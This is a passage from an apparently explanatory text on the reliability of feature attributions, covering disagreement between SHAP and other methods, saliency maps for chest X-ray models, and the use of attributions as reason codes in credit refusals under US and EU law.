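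Practitioners seldom resolve disagreements between explanations by measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose SHAP in 67% of the disagreements that involved it and the gradient multiplied by the input in 7%. They often justified the choice by the theory behind a method, how recent it was, or how well the result matched their intuition. The paper's headline figure, that 86% resort to arbitrary rules or don't know what to do, comes from only 14 people who had encountered such disagreements at work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested measuring fidelity.

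### Different models, same decision

Explanations can also differ between models that make the same decision. Thackshanaramana compared SHAP attributions for four tree ensembles and logistic regression, using only cases where all five models predicted the same class. In 35.4% of 93,510 comparisons, the rank correlation between two models' attributions was below 0.5. The correlation averaged 0.68 between two tree ensembles and 0.42 between a tree ensemble and logistic regression. For defendants in the COMPAS data whom both XGBoost and logistic regression rated as high risk, the feature with the largest attribution was earlier convictions for XGBoost and age for logistic regression.

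The paper also proves that if features interact in the process that generated the data, SHAP attributions from a tree model and a linear model will agree less, on average, than those from two tree models, however much data there is. Trees will learn the interaction, so one feature's SHAP value can depend on the values of other features. Linear models can't learn it, because in them a feature's SHAP value depends only on that feature's own value. The experiments fit this prediction. The disagreement rate was 12% on a banknote dataset with four features and little interaction, and 61% on a text dataset with 856 features.

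Models are equivalent in the theorem if they make the same decisions, which is a weak condition. Suppose three lenders accept only people who have both a steady job and savings. Among background applicants, 90% have a steady job and 50% have savings, and the two features are independent. One lender uses a tree that outputs 1 for people with both and 0 for everyone else. The other two add up points and accept anyone above a threshold. All three refuse an applicant who has savings but no steady job.

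| Lender's model | Accepts if | Attribution of job | Attribution of savings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tree | Output is 1 | −0.675 | +0.225 |
| Job + savings | Score above 1.5 | −0.9 | +0.5 |
| Job + 3 × savings | Score above 3.5 | −0.9 | +1.5 |

The three models make the same decision for every possible applicant, but savings ranks first in the last model and second in the other two. The last two are both linear, so rankings can differ even between models of the same class. This happens because SHAP explains the models' scores, which can differ even when their decisions are the same. If two models gave the same score for every combination of features, their marginal SHAP values would be identical, whatever their class.

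The evidence that model class is the main cause is also weak. Thackshanaramana retrained XGBoost on the same data with different random seeds and got a correlation of exactly 1, but XGBoost's default settings involve no randomness, so the retrained models were probably identical. Between neural networks of the same type, 34% of correlations were below 0.5. Replacing SHAP with LIME shrank the gap between tree–tree and tree–linear agreement from 0.26 to 0.08.

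### Different encodings, same model

A feature's attribution can depend on how the feature is represented, even when the model and attribution method stay the same. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025), in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, examined a model that uses US census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000. For one person, age was the most important feature, with an attribution of magnitude 0.99. The researchers then divided ages into 12 equal bands and replaced each age with the median of its band. With the same model and SHAP software, the magnitude of age's attribution fell to 0.37, and age dropped to fifth in importance.

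Grouping ages into bands can hide a sharp threshold in a model. If the model deducts points from anyone under 31, and grouping replaces a 30-year-old's age with the band's median of 32, the deduction disappears from the explanation. Grouping also changes the background cases, which can make an unusual age look ordinary.

The rank of age changed by as many as 20 places. When age had been the top feature, it often dropped three to five places. Merging white and Asian people, or white and Black people, into one category could reduce the importance of race to nearly zero. An auditor who sees a low attribution for race therefore needs to know how the data represented race.

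### What agreement between methods establishes

Methods often disagree, so an explanation can seem more trustworthy when several of them produce it. Their agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on the choices on which they differ. If LIME with two different widths, SHAP and Integrated Gradients all rank the debt ratio first, that ranking isn't due to the choice of width or path.

But methods can agree because they share an assumption. SHAP and Integrated Gradients give income the same attribution for Lender A as for Lender B, and so does LIME if it replaces "absent" features with the average applicant's values. None of the three therefore shows that a small raise helps with one lender and hurts with the other. In Xie and Al-Moubayed's language-model experiment, the attribution methods agreed with one another far more than with the measured effects.

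Developers can train a model so that different explanation methods agree more closely about it. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats the amount of disagreement as something to control during training, alongside accuracy. The resulting model may be easier to explain if training has made it smoother or closer to linear, but developers would have to check this separately.

Similarly, agreement between different models' attributions doesn't show that the attributions are right for any particular model. Thackshanaramana averaged the correlations between four models' attributions for each case. A fifth model's attributions agreed with theirs in 89% of cases where the average was above 0.7, and in 34% of cases where it was below 0.5. A lender choosing between models could use this average to find applicants whose stated reasons would change with the choice.

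Disagreement between attribution methods can be more informative than agreement if the methods should agree. On a linear model, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline give the same numbers when they use the same baseline. If they don't, and sampling error can't explain the difference, the model isn't linear between the baseline and the case, so no single slope describes it there.

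## Do saliency maps show what an image model relied on, as in medical diagnosis?

A chest X-ray of 320 by 320 pixels has 102,400 features. Their attributions are too many to read as a list, so doctors see them as a saliency map, often called a heat map. A doctor who sees bright colours over an enlarged heart may conclude that the model based its diagnosis on the heart.

### From pixels to a heat map

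A gradient map is based on the slope of the model's score for one class, such as pneumonia, with respect to each pixel. Many programs display only the size of the slope, so a pixel gets the same colour whether brightening it would raise or lower the score. Gradient maps also tend to look speckled. SmoothGrad reduces the speckle by averaging the maps for noisy copies of the image.

Guided backpropagation, another variant, sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network's ReLU units. Its maps have sharp outlines that people find appealing.

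Grad-CAM is coarser. The last convolutional layer of an image network contains many channels, and each channel is a small grid of numbers that record how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives channel $A^k$ a weight $\alpha_k^c$, which is the average slope of the score for class $c$ with respect to that channel's cells. It then adds up the weighted channels and sets negative totals to zero:

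$$\text{map}_c = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

Suppose a small network divides an X-ray into four regions and has two channels. One channel responds to hazy tissue and the other to printed letters, like the marker a hospital puts in the corner of its images. The training images with letters came from a clinic where few patients had pneumonia, so the pneumonia score is the average of the first channel minus the average of the second. The weights are then ¼ and −¼.

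| Region | Haze channel | Letter channel | Weighted sum | Grad-CAM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Upper left | 8 | 0 | +2 | 2 |
| Upper right | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower right | 0 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

The weighted sums add up to the score of 1. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, point out that the sums match the score, apart from a constant, for any network that averages each channel and then combines the averages linearly. For such a network, the full map only divides the score among locations in the image. Grad-CAM also drops the negative values, so the letters disappear from the map even though they lower the score from 2 to 1.

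The map correctly shows that something in the upper left raised the score, but not what it was. If the first channel responded to chest tubes instead of haze, a tube in that region could produce the same map. Saliency maps, like other attributions, also don't show whether the network needed both of two hot spots.

Software usually rescales each map before displaying it, so a weak response can look as bright as a strong one. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) note in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that rescaling also hides the completeness of Integrated Gradients, because viewers can't tell from the colours what the attributions add up to.

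Rudin's 2018 paper shows a photo of a dog with two saliency maps, one for the class "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute". The maps look essentially the same. Both could be accurate, since a network can use the same part of an image to score several classes, but they don't explain why the network chose "Siberian husky".

### Randomising the network

If a saliency map describes what a network has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues tested this in two ways. First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down to the input, and compared the maps at each stage. Second, they shuffled the training labels and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. That network could only guess on new images, so its maps should differ from those of a network trained on the correct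 labels.

They used a large network for everyday photographs and smaller ones for handwritten digits and clothing.

| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline of the object stays | Signs change, outline of the object stays |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Still highlights most of the digit |

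Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided backpropagation map, also failed the first test. The maps that failed looked much like the output of an edge detector, which finds sharp transitions in an image without using any model.

Some saliency methods multiply the gradient by the input. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the background pixels are 0, so the product is 0 there whatever the gradient is. Even random gradients would therefore produce a speckled picture of the digit, which a viewer could mistake for an explanation.

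### Objections to the sanity checks

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the results of sanity checks depend on the task. A digit image contains nothing but the digit, so an untrained network may also respond to the digit. The correct map for the trained network could then look like the map for the untrained one without any fault in the method.

Yona and Greenfeld designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes a rectangle or a circle, and they trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. In another, they paired photos from two groups of classes, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first group. In both tasks, guided backpropagation and the plain gradient highlighted the relevant object and gave visibly different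 maps for an untrained network. Yona and Greenfeld judged this mostly by looking at example maps, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but in these tasks they at least knew what a correct map should highlight.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to how the test compares maps. A common measure is the structural similarity index, which multiplies a term for average brightness by

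$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of two maps in a small patch, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about zero and so is the index. A program that ignored the network and coloured pixels at random would therefore pass with one of the best possible scores. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which may help them pass.

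The choice of measure also affected the original results. Adebayo and colleagues found that, on everyday photographs, the structural similarity between Grad-CAM's maps before and after randomisation was about as high as for the two methods that failed.

Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above them can't either, so the lake should stay dark in the maps from before and after randomisation. In networks with skip connections, which carry signals past a layer unchanged, randomising one layer may barely affect the output. Binder and colleagues also ran occlusion tests, which cover parts of the image and measure how the prediction changes. Guided backpropagation did substantially better in these tests than the plain gradient and Integrated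 Gradients, although it did worse than both under randomisation.

None of these critics disputes that an explanation has to depend on the model. If a map stays the same after someone randomises the whole network, that still has to be accounted for, and the cause might be the method or the task. But passing this randomisation check has turned out to mean little. Chapagai and colleagues ran it on two chest X-ray models and found almost no correlation between the maps before and after they randomised the final layer. For one of the models, this result was nearly guaranteed, because Grad-CAM uses the final layer's weights to combine the channels.

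### Do the maps find the disease?

Radiology allows a different test, in which researchers check whether the map highlights the same area that radiologists outlined as abnormal. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020) compared eight methods on two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863 images, some showing pneumonia.

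They treated each pixel's colour in the saliency map as a prediction of whether that pixel lay inside the radiologist's outline. Their score, the area under the precision–recall curve, is high if the map highlights the outlined area and little else, and is 1 for a perfect map.

| What located the abnormality | Pneumothorax | Pneumonia |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |
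| Best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| Average of earlier patients' outlines | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Network trained to locate the abnormality | 0.404 | 0.596 |

The third row uses the same average picture for every patient, so it can't reflect anything about an individual X-ray. Only one of the eight methods, XRAI, which scores whole regions, did significantly better than this average picture. But XRAI failed the randomisation test on both collections, while guided backpropagation passed it, having failed in Adebayo and colleagues' study. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from an untrained network matched the radiologists' boxes better than maps from the trained network did.

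Arun and colleagues recommend using a network trained for localisation to locate disease. This is sensible, but it doesn't show what a classifier relied on. If a classifier recognised pneumothorax by the chest tube used to treat it, a faithful map would highlight the tube and score poorly on localisation. Poor localisation can therefore result from the map, the model or both.

A 2022 study led by Adriel Saporta, Pranav Rajpurkar and Matthew Lungren compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on ten conditions, including lung lesions and enlarged hearts, according to Harvard Medical School's *Research suggests that compared with human clinicians, image heat maps underperform*. All seven methods consistently did worse than the radiologists, as Ridley reports in *Solving the 'black box'*.

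Chapagai and colleagues measured the gap on 520 findings from the same Stanford benchmark, using a convolutional network and a vision transformer, which processes an image as a grid of patches. They counted a hit when the map's brightest point fell inside the reference outline. Radiologists who marked one representative point hit 88.8% of the findings. Grad-CAM hit 57.5% for the convolutional network and 38.1% for the transformer. The convolutional network's rate varied by condition, from 96% for enlarged hearts at the hospital that supplied its training data to 5% for thickening of the lung's lining at two hospitals in Hanoi.

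Locating a lesion with saliency maps can be even harder in three-dimensional scans. *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images* reports a test in which a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network without knowing which model had produced them. Of these maps, 37 highlighted the slice that contained the lesion, and none pointed to the lesion's core.

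### Do the maps reveal mistakes?

A hospital might accept imprecise maps if they looked wrong when the model was wrong. Chapagai and colleagues tested this on 25,554 X-rays from the US and Vietnam. They measured how concentrated each map was on the chest by dividing the share of the map's colour inside the chest by the chest's share of the image. A value of 1 means the colour is spread evenly over the image.

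When the models flagged a disease, they were wrong 47% to 66% of the time, depending on the model and hospital. At the training hospital, a randomly chosen correct flag had a more concentrated saliency map than a randomly chosen wrong one 48% of the time for the convolutional network and 52% for the transformer, which is close to the 50% expected by chance. The models' confidence was higher for the correct flag 65% and 66% of the time.

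Adding the map to a confidence-based error detector improved this figure by at most about one percentage point at any hospital, and in Hanoi it made detection worse for the convolutional network. At the training hospital, more concentrated maps were slightly more likely to accompany errors once the researchers accounted for confidence, but in Hanoi they were more likely to accompany correct flags. A detector calibrated at the training hospital therefore treated concentrated maps in Hanoi as a sign of error when they were a sign of correctness. Much of the change probably came from differences in which diseases the models flagged.

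This measure is coarse, because a map can highlight an area inside the chest that is nowhere near the lesion. A radiologist might notice problems that the measure misses, but the study did not test that. A map that looks anatomically reasonable still should not reassure anyone, since wrong flags usually had such maps too.

The problem remains in vision-language models, which answer written questions about images. In *Attention Without Grounding*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) hid one small patch of a chest X-ray at a time and measured how much the model's answer shifted. They compared the results with maps of the model's attention, the internal weights that determine how much each part of the image contributes to later processing.

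Attention was not a useful guide to the effect of hiding an image patch in three versions of MedGemma, Google's medical model. The two had a correlation of −0.05 to −0.17 on one dataset, and about +0.06 for the base model on another. Integrated Gradients did no better, as its scores had a correlation of −0.21 to −0.28 with the size of the effect on the first dataset. These results fit with Bilodeau and colleagues' tests, in which attribution methods performed at near-random levels on images.

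Another model, LLaVA-RAD, had a positive correlation of 0.14, but it gave the same answer without the image 99.1% of the time, so its saliency map could hardly show which parts of the image mattered.

Hiding one patch at a time can also miss evidence that the model uses, for instance if signs of disease in either lung are enough, as in the earlier OR model. Sadanandan and Behzadan also use two ordinary X-ray classifiers to show that their methods can identify good maps, but the contrast with MedGemma is not always large. The brightest point on one classifier's map fell inside the radiologist's outline in 37.5% of cases, compared with 51% for the best method on MedGemma.

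Training a model on where radiologists look doesn't necessarily make its saliency maps match where they look. *CheXthought* (2026) reports that the correlation between Grad-CAM maps and radiologists' visual attention on 300 X-rays was 0.083 without such training and −0.004 with it. Given such low agreement, a doctor can't assume that the model interprets the X-ray as a colleague would. The maps could still be faithful, because the model may rely on different things than radiologists do.

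### Do the maps help clinicians?

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), the largest of the trials described here, tested whether saliency maps keep clinicians from being misled by a bad model. It randomised 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Participants read short descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were as causes.

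Each participant saw two cases without AI and six with AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a deliberately biased one. About half the participants also saw heat maps. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

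| Help from AI | Change in accuracy from 73.0% | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +0.5 to +5.2 |
| Standard model with maps | +4.4 points | +2.0 to +6.9 |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with maps | −9.1 points | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The maps recovered an estimated 2.3 points of the accuracy lost to the biased model, but the confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2. The maps could therefore prevent more than half of the loss or make it slightly worse. Even with maps, accuracy remained well below the baseline.

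Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the misleading maps to be obvious, with the model focused entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the disease. This made the test easier for participants. However, the study may still have underestimated how much the maps can help, because participants answered a web survey, and clinicians with more experience of reading such images might have understood the maps better.

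Smaller studies since then have had mixed results. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians were right 25% of the time on cases the AI got wrong, whether they saw only its answer, saw its answer with a saliency map, or had no AI. Because the wrong advice did no measurable harm, this result can't show whether saliency maps prevent such harm.

*A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) compared heat maps with other formats, such as a box around the abnormality plus a written report. Physicians made the most false diagnoses with heat maps and the fewest with the box and report, but even then 32% of diagnoses were false. Each physician saw only one correct and one incorrect AI diagnosis per format, so the ranking could easily depend on which cases appeared with which explanation.

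Many medical studies of explanations don't test how they affect the people who read the images. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Mammography*, a systematic review, found 14 studies, none of which measured the effect on these readers or their workflow. Five judged the explanations only by whether they looked plausible.

### Catching shortcuts

The strongest argument for saliency maps is that they can expose a model that has learned something absurd. If a pneumonia model's map is brightest over the letters in the corner of the X-ray, a developer can see the problem even if the map doesn't outline the lungs precisely. The developer can then cover the letters and run the model again to check whether its prediction changes.

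Ribeiro and colleagues gave an early demonstration of this with LIME. They trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. Before seeing explanations, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. Afterwards, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no separate control group, so some students may have changed their minds because they had a second look, but it is hard to attribute the increase from 12 to 25 to that alone.

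Snow is an easy shortcut to find, because it occupies its own part of the picture and everyone recognises it. Low bone density is harder to find, because a clinician who sees colour over the ribs and spine has to work out that the model is estimating age and using it instead of the signs of pneumonia. A shortcut can also overlap with the disease, as a chest tube does, or cover the whole image, as a difference in brightness between two scanners would. In the four-region example, Grad-CAM does not highlight the hospital's letters at all, because they lower the score.

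It is much less certain how often maps reveal a shortcut that nobody already suspects. The trial by Jabbour and colleagues comes closest to measuring this, because the researchers built the bias into the model and the clinicians had to notice it themselves. The central estimate was that maps recovered about a fifth of the lost accuracy, but they may have recovered none. However, the trial measured diagnoses, and some clinicians may have noticed a strange map and still followed the prediction.

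The data from Chapagai and colleagues give a rough limit on how many errors an alarm could catch if it went off whenever a map was less concentrated on the chest than an evenly coloured image. Fewer than 3% of the convolutional network's flags would have set it off, while at least 47% of its flags were wrong at every hospital. Even if all of those alarms had accompanied errors, they would have caught only about 6% of the errors. With the transformer, between 21% and 51% of flags would have set off the alarm, because its Grad-CAM maps were close to uniform. These figures show that about half of a model's flags can be wrong even when its maps hardly ever point away from the chest. They don't give a detection rate for shortcuts, because nobody knows how many of the errors came from them.

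## Can attributions give a refused credit applicant the reasons and the remedy?

A refused loan applicant usually has only the lender's letter, whereas a doctor who doubts a saliency map can still look at the X-ray. The applicant may want the letter to give the principal reasons for the refusal, explain the procedure behind it, and offer a way to get a different decision. US law requires lenders to give the reasons, and EU law gives people a right to an account of the procedure, but neither guarantees a way to get a different decision.

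### Reasons in US law

Refusals of credit are covered by the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements the Act and is the responsibility of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The regulation's *§ 1002.9 Notifications* gives lenders 30 days from a completed application to notify the applicant. A lender that refuses credit must either state specific reasons or tell the applicant how to request them. Saying that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough.

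The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the reasons to accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored. The lender can't leave out a principal reason, even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear, as with the age of a car. There is no fixed number of reasons, but more than four are unlikely to help. Lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against an applicant, so a letter may list "length of residence" without saying that the residence was too short.

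This last rule suits attributions, because a single attribution doesn't reliably show the direction of a feature's effect. A lender that gives a reason simply as "income" doesn't claim that a higher income would have helped.

The reasons must also come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. If a lender automatically refuses anyone who has declared bankruptcy, the letter must name the bankruptcy, and attributions for the credit score are irrelevant.

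The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) told lenders that using a complex algorithm did not excuse them from giving specific reasons. A second circular (CFPB, 2023) told them not to pick reasons from the checklist on a sample form when none of them fits. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025. *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB*, from the trade group America's Credit Unions, quotes the bureau as saying that such withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but that it should not enforce or rely on the guidance in the meantime.

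Regulation B still requires creditors to give accurate, specific reasons. The withdrawals did not change the regulation. The CFPB did amend it, effective 21 July 2026, but the main changes concern discrimination claims based on a policy's effects, the discouragement of applicants, and special-purpose credit programs, according to the law firm Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*.

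Separate guidance covers how banks check their own models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other bank regulators, replaced a 2011 framework. It is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. It excludes generative and agentic AI but covers other machine learning models, which would include a typical credit score. When it is impractical to evaluate a model's theoretical construction, the guidance suggests alternatives such as "interpretability measures" or comparison with other models.

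The guidance sets no enforceable standards, and regulators won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. The law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the same revision rescinded 1997 guidance on examining credit scoring models. Regulators therefore encourage banks to use tools like SHAP internally but give them no test of whether the results are accurate enough for a letter to an applicant.

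### The procedure in EU law

In the leading European case, a mobile phone operator refused an Austrian customer, known as CK, a contract for €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her credit standing insufficient. When she asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court, its explanation even suggested that she was creditworthy.

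The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the General Data Protection Regulation entitles people subject to automated credit assessments to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible enough for them to contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

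Attributions alone can't show what a change in an applicant's data would have done. Lenders A, B and C had identical attributions, although a small raise would have had a different effect with each. To find out the effect of a change, a lender has to run the model on the changed data.

*Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, explains that a company citing trade secrets to withhold information must still give it to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

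Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to a clear explanation of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness, and applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The obligations on stand-alone high-risk systems were originally due to start on 2 August 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, but the European Parliament's *Text adopted by Parliament, 1st reading/single reading* (2026) postpones them to 2 December 2027.

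Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act from those obligations, so an applicant could argue that it already applies. A lender could argue that it does not apply yet either, because it depends on the system being classified as high-risk. Until someone settles this, the data protection ruling is the safer basis for a request.

### How attributions become reason codes

Lenders call the standard phrases in their letters reason codes. A lender can get from attributions to reason codes in four steps:

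1. Choose a background group and calculate the applicant's attributions against it.
2. Add up the attributions of features that describe the same thing, such as several measures of missed payments.
3. Keep the ones that lowered the score, and sort them by size.
4. Translate the largest, usually up to four, into phrases such as "length of residence".

The CFPB's commentary describes two acceptable methods for selecting the reasons for a refusal when a lender uses a scoring system. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average points of a group. One method uses all applicants as the group, and the other uses only those who scored at or slightly above the minimum for approval. When the score is a sum of separate points for each feature, as in a traditional scorecard, this comparison gives exactly the same numbers as marginal SHAP with that group as the background.

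The choice of group can change the top reason. Suppose a lender uses the linear credit score (2 × income − 30 × debt ratio) and approves anyone who scores 0 or more. An applicant with an income of 4 and a debt ratio of 0.5 scores 8 − 15 = −7.

| Compared with | Their average income | Their average debt ratio | Attribution of income | Attribution of debt ratio | Top reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
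| All applicants | 5 | 0.4 | −2 | −3 | Debt ratio |
| Applicants at the cut-off | 6 | 0.4 | −4 | −3 | Income |
| Approved applicants | 6.5 | 0.25 | −5 | −7.5 | Debt ratio |

The commentary accepts either all applicants or applicants at the cut-off as the comparison group, so either reason could lawfully come first. It allows comparison with approved applicants only if the results are substantially similar to those of one of the two listed methods. With two features, the letter would name both, but with hundreds, the order determines which ones the applicant is told about.

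The background also affects the sum of the attributions. Against applicants at the cut-off, they sum to −7, which is how far this applicant is from approval. Against all applicants, they sum to −5, because the average applicant scores −2. An applicant who followed the letter based on all applicants and raised both features to the average would still score −2 and be refused again.

The top reason also depends on how features are grouped. If the lender split the debt ratio into credit cards, car loans and student loans, each might get −1 when the applicant is compared with all applicants. Income, at −2, would then become the top reason, although the debts together would still count more against the applicant.

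Complex models are a harder case because they don't give an applicant a separate number of points for each factor. SHAP creates such numbers using the convention that interactions are divided equally among the features involved. The commentary's test of similarity to the older methods is hard to apply when those methods have no factor scores to use.

Some versions of SHAP could also make the letter inaccurate. Conditional SHAP can credit a feature that the model never uses, and a letter naming that feature would break the rule that reasons must come from factors the lender scored. Marginal SHAP avoids this, but it can assign zero to a feature that determines the output, as in the example by Létoffé and colleagues. The letter would then omit a principal reason.

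### Are attributions good enough for the letter?

In 2022, the non-profit FinRegLab and researchers at Stanford published tests of tools for explaining credit models, including open-source tools and tools from seven companies. Some could reliably identify features that drove a model's predictions, but performance varied and no tool was best for every purpose. Similarly, marginal SHAP picked out influential features in Chen and colleagues' experiment on loan defaults.

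These results support using attributions to find features that matter to a given model, but they don't show that the reasons would stay the same if the model changed. In Thackshanaramana's comparisons, models that made the same decision often had quite different feature rankings, so an applicant's reasons may depend on which of several equally acceptable models the lender chose.

Lenders still have a reasonable case for using attributions. Regulation B requires the principal factors but leaves the method open. It has long allowed different baselines that can produce different top reasons, so compliance has never depended on there being one correct ranking. A letter that lists "missed payments" can help an applicant find a mistake in their credit record, even if it gives no direction or size. Many of the faults of attributions are tolerable for that purpose.

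Ruling out complex models could also mean refusing more good borrowers. International Banker's *To Improve Financial Inclusion, AI-Powered Credit Models Must Be Transparent and Contestable* (2026) describes applicants who have little credit history but pay their rent and bills on time. A model that uses their bank transactions may identify them as good borrowers when a conventional score can't. The article quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying in July that AI could further expand access to credit for such people. Her point was about access, and a lender can widen access while giving poor reasons to the people it refuses. But if the alternative is a simpler model that leads to more of these applicants being refused, a somewhat imprecise refusal letter may be worth accepting.

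The case for using SHAP to give reasons is strongest for models that are close to a sum of separate effects, where SHAP nearly reproduces the method that regulators already accept. The case is weaker when interactions are large or many features overlap, and it doesn't extend to advice. In *Shapley Values and the Reason for Explanation*, a talk for US insurance regulators, Sheh (2026) distinguishes explanations that only justify one decision from those that let people predict others. Sheh puts SHAP in the first group and warns that a waterfall plot doesn't show what happens after a small change.

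### Why a reason is not a remedy

A remedy has to work in practice, where changing one feature often changes another. The applicant with a score of −7 earns $40,000 a year and spends $20,000 on debt payments. The debt ratio is payments divided by income, so a raise changes both income and the debt ratio.

| Situation | Income | Debt ratio | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As refused | 4 | 0.5 | −7 |
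| Only the income figure changes | 5 | 0.5 | −5 |
| $10,000 raise, same debt payments | 5 | 0.4 | −2 |
| $10,000 raise, plus a car loan that costs $9,000 a year | 5 | 0.58 | −7.4 |
| $15,000 raise, same debt payments | 5.5 | 0.36 | +0.1 |

The second row measures only the influence of income. An applicant who relied on it would think they needed an income of $75,000 to get the loan, when about $55,000 would be enough if their payments stayed the same. But if they had to buy a car to reach a better-paid job, their score would fall.

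These problems can arise even with simple models. For nonlinear models, Fokkema and colleagues identified a further problem, which is that no attribution method can always be both robust and a reliable guide to which way an applicant should change their inputs.

Other reasons are no use as advice because the applicant can't act on them. For example, an applicant can lengthen their time at an address only by waiting, and by then the lender may have a new model or a different cut-off.

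### The model's response and the effect in the world

Whether a change would get the applicant the loan is a separate question from whether it would make them more likely to repay. In *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation, Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues use a simulation to show how the answers can differ. Scott Lundberg, who helped to create SHAP, co-wrote the article.

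One study simulated data on 10,000 customers of a subscription business and trained a tree ensemble to predict who would renew. The simulation set the true effect of every feature, so the SHAP plots could be compared with those effects.

| Feature | Pattern in the SHAP plot | True effect on renewal |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More bugs reported | Renewal more likely | None |
| Larger discount | Renewal less likely | Slightly more likely |
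| More spending on adverts | Renewal more likely | None |
| Stronger regional economy | Renewal more likely | More likely |

The model and the attributions were working as intended. Customers who need the product use it more, so they run into and report more bugs, and they tend to renew. Sales staff give the largest discounts to the customers who seem least interested. The data didn't include how much each customer needed the product, so the model used bug reports and discounts as proxies for it. These proxies help the model predict renewals, but the plots don't show that introducing bugs or cutting discounts would lead more customers to renew.

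The attribution to advertising was misleading for another reason. The company spent more on advertising to customers who used the product heavily or had recently upgraded, both of which affect renewal. The model relied on advertising spend because it summarised both factors in a single number.

Dillon and colleagues could correct this error because they had data on usage and upgrades. They used a method called double machine learning:

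1. Predict advertising from the features that might influence both advertising and renewal.
2. Predict renewal from the same features.
3. Check whether the part of advertising that the first model couldn't predict is related to the part of renewal that the second couldn't predict.

The adjusted analysis correctly found no evidence of an effect (p = 0.85). The same adjustment can't fix the result for discounts, because nobody measured how much customers needed the product. Finding the effect of discounts would take something like an experiment that assigned them at random.

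Credit models can make the same kinds of error. If people with newer cars repay more often because they are wealthier, a model may give points for a newer car. An applicant who borrowed to buy one could then gain points while becoming less able to repay. The attribution would describe the model correctly and the applicant might get the loan, but the lender would have been better off refusing.

### Attributions that use a causal graph

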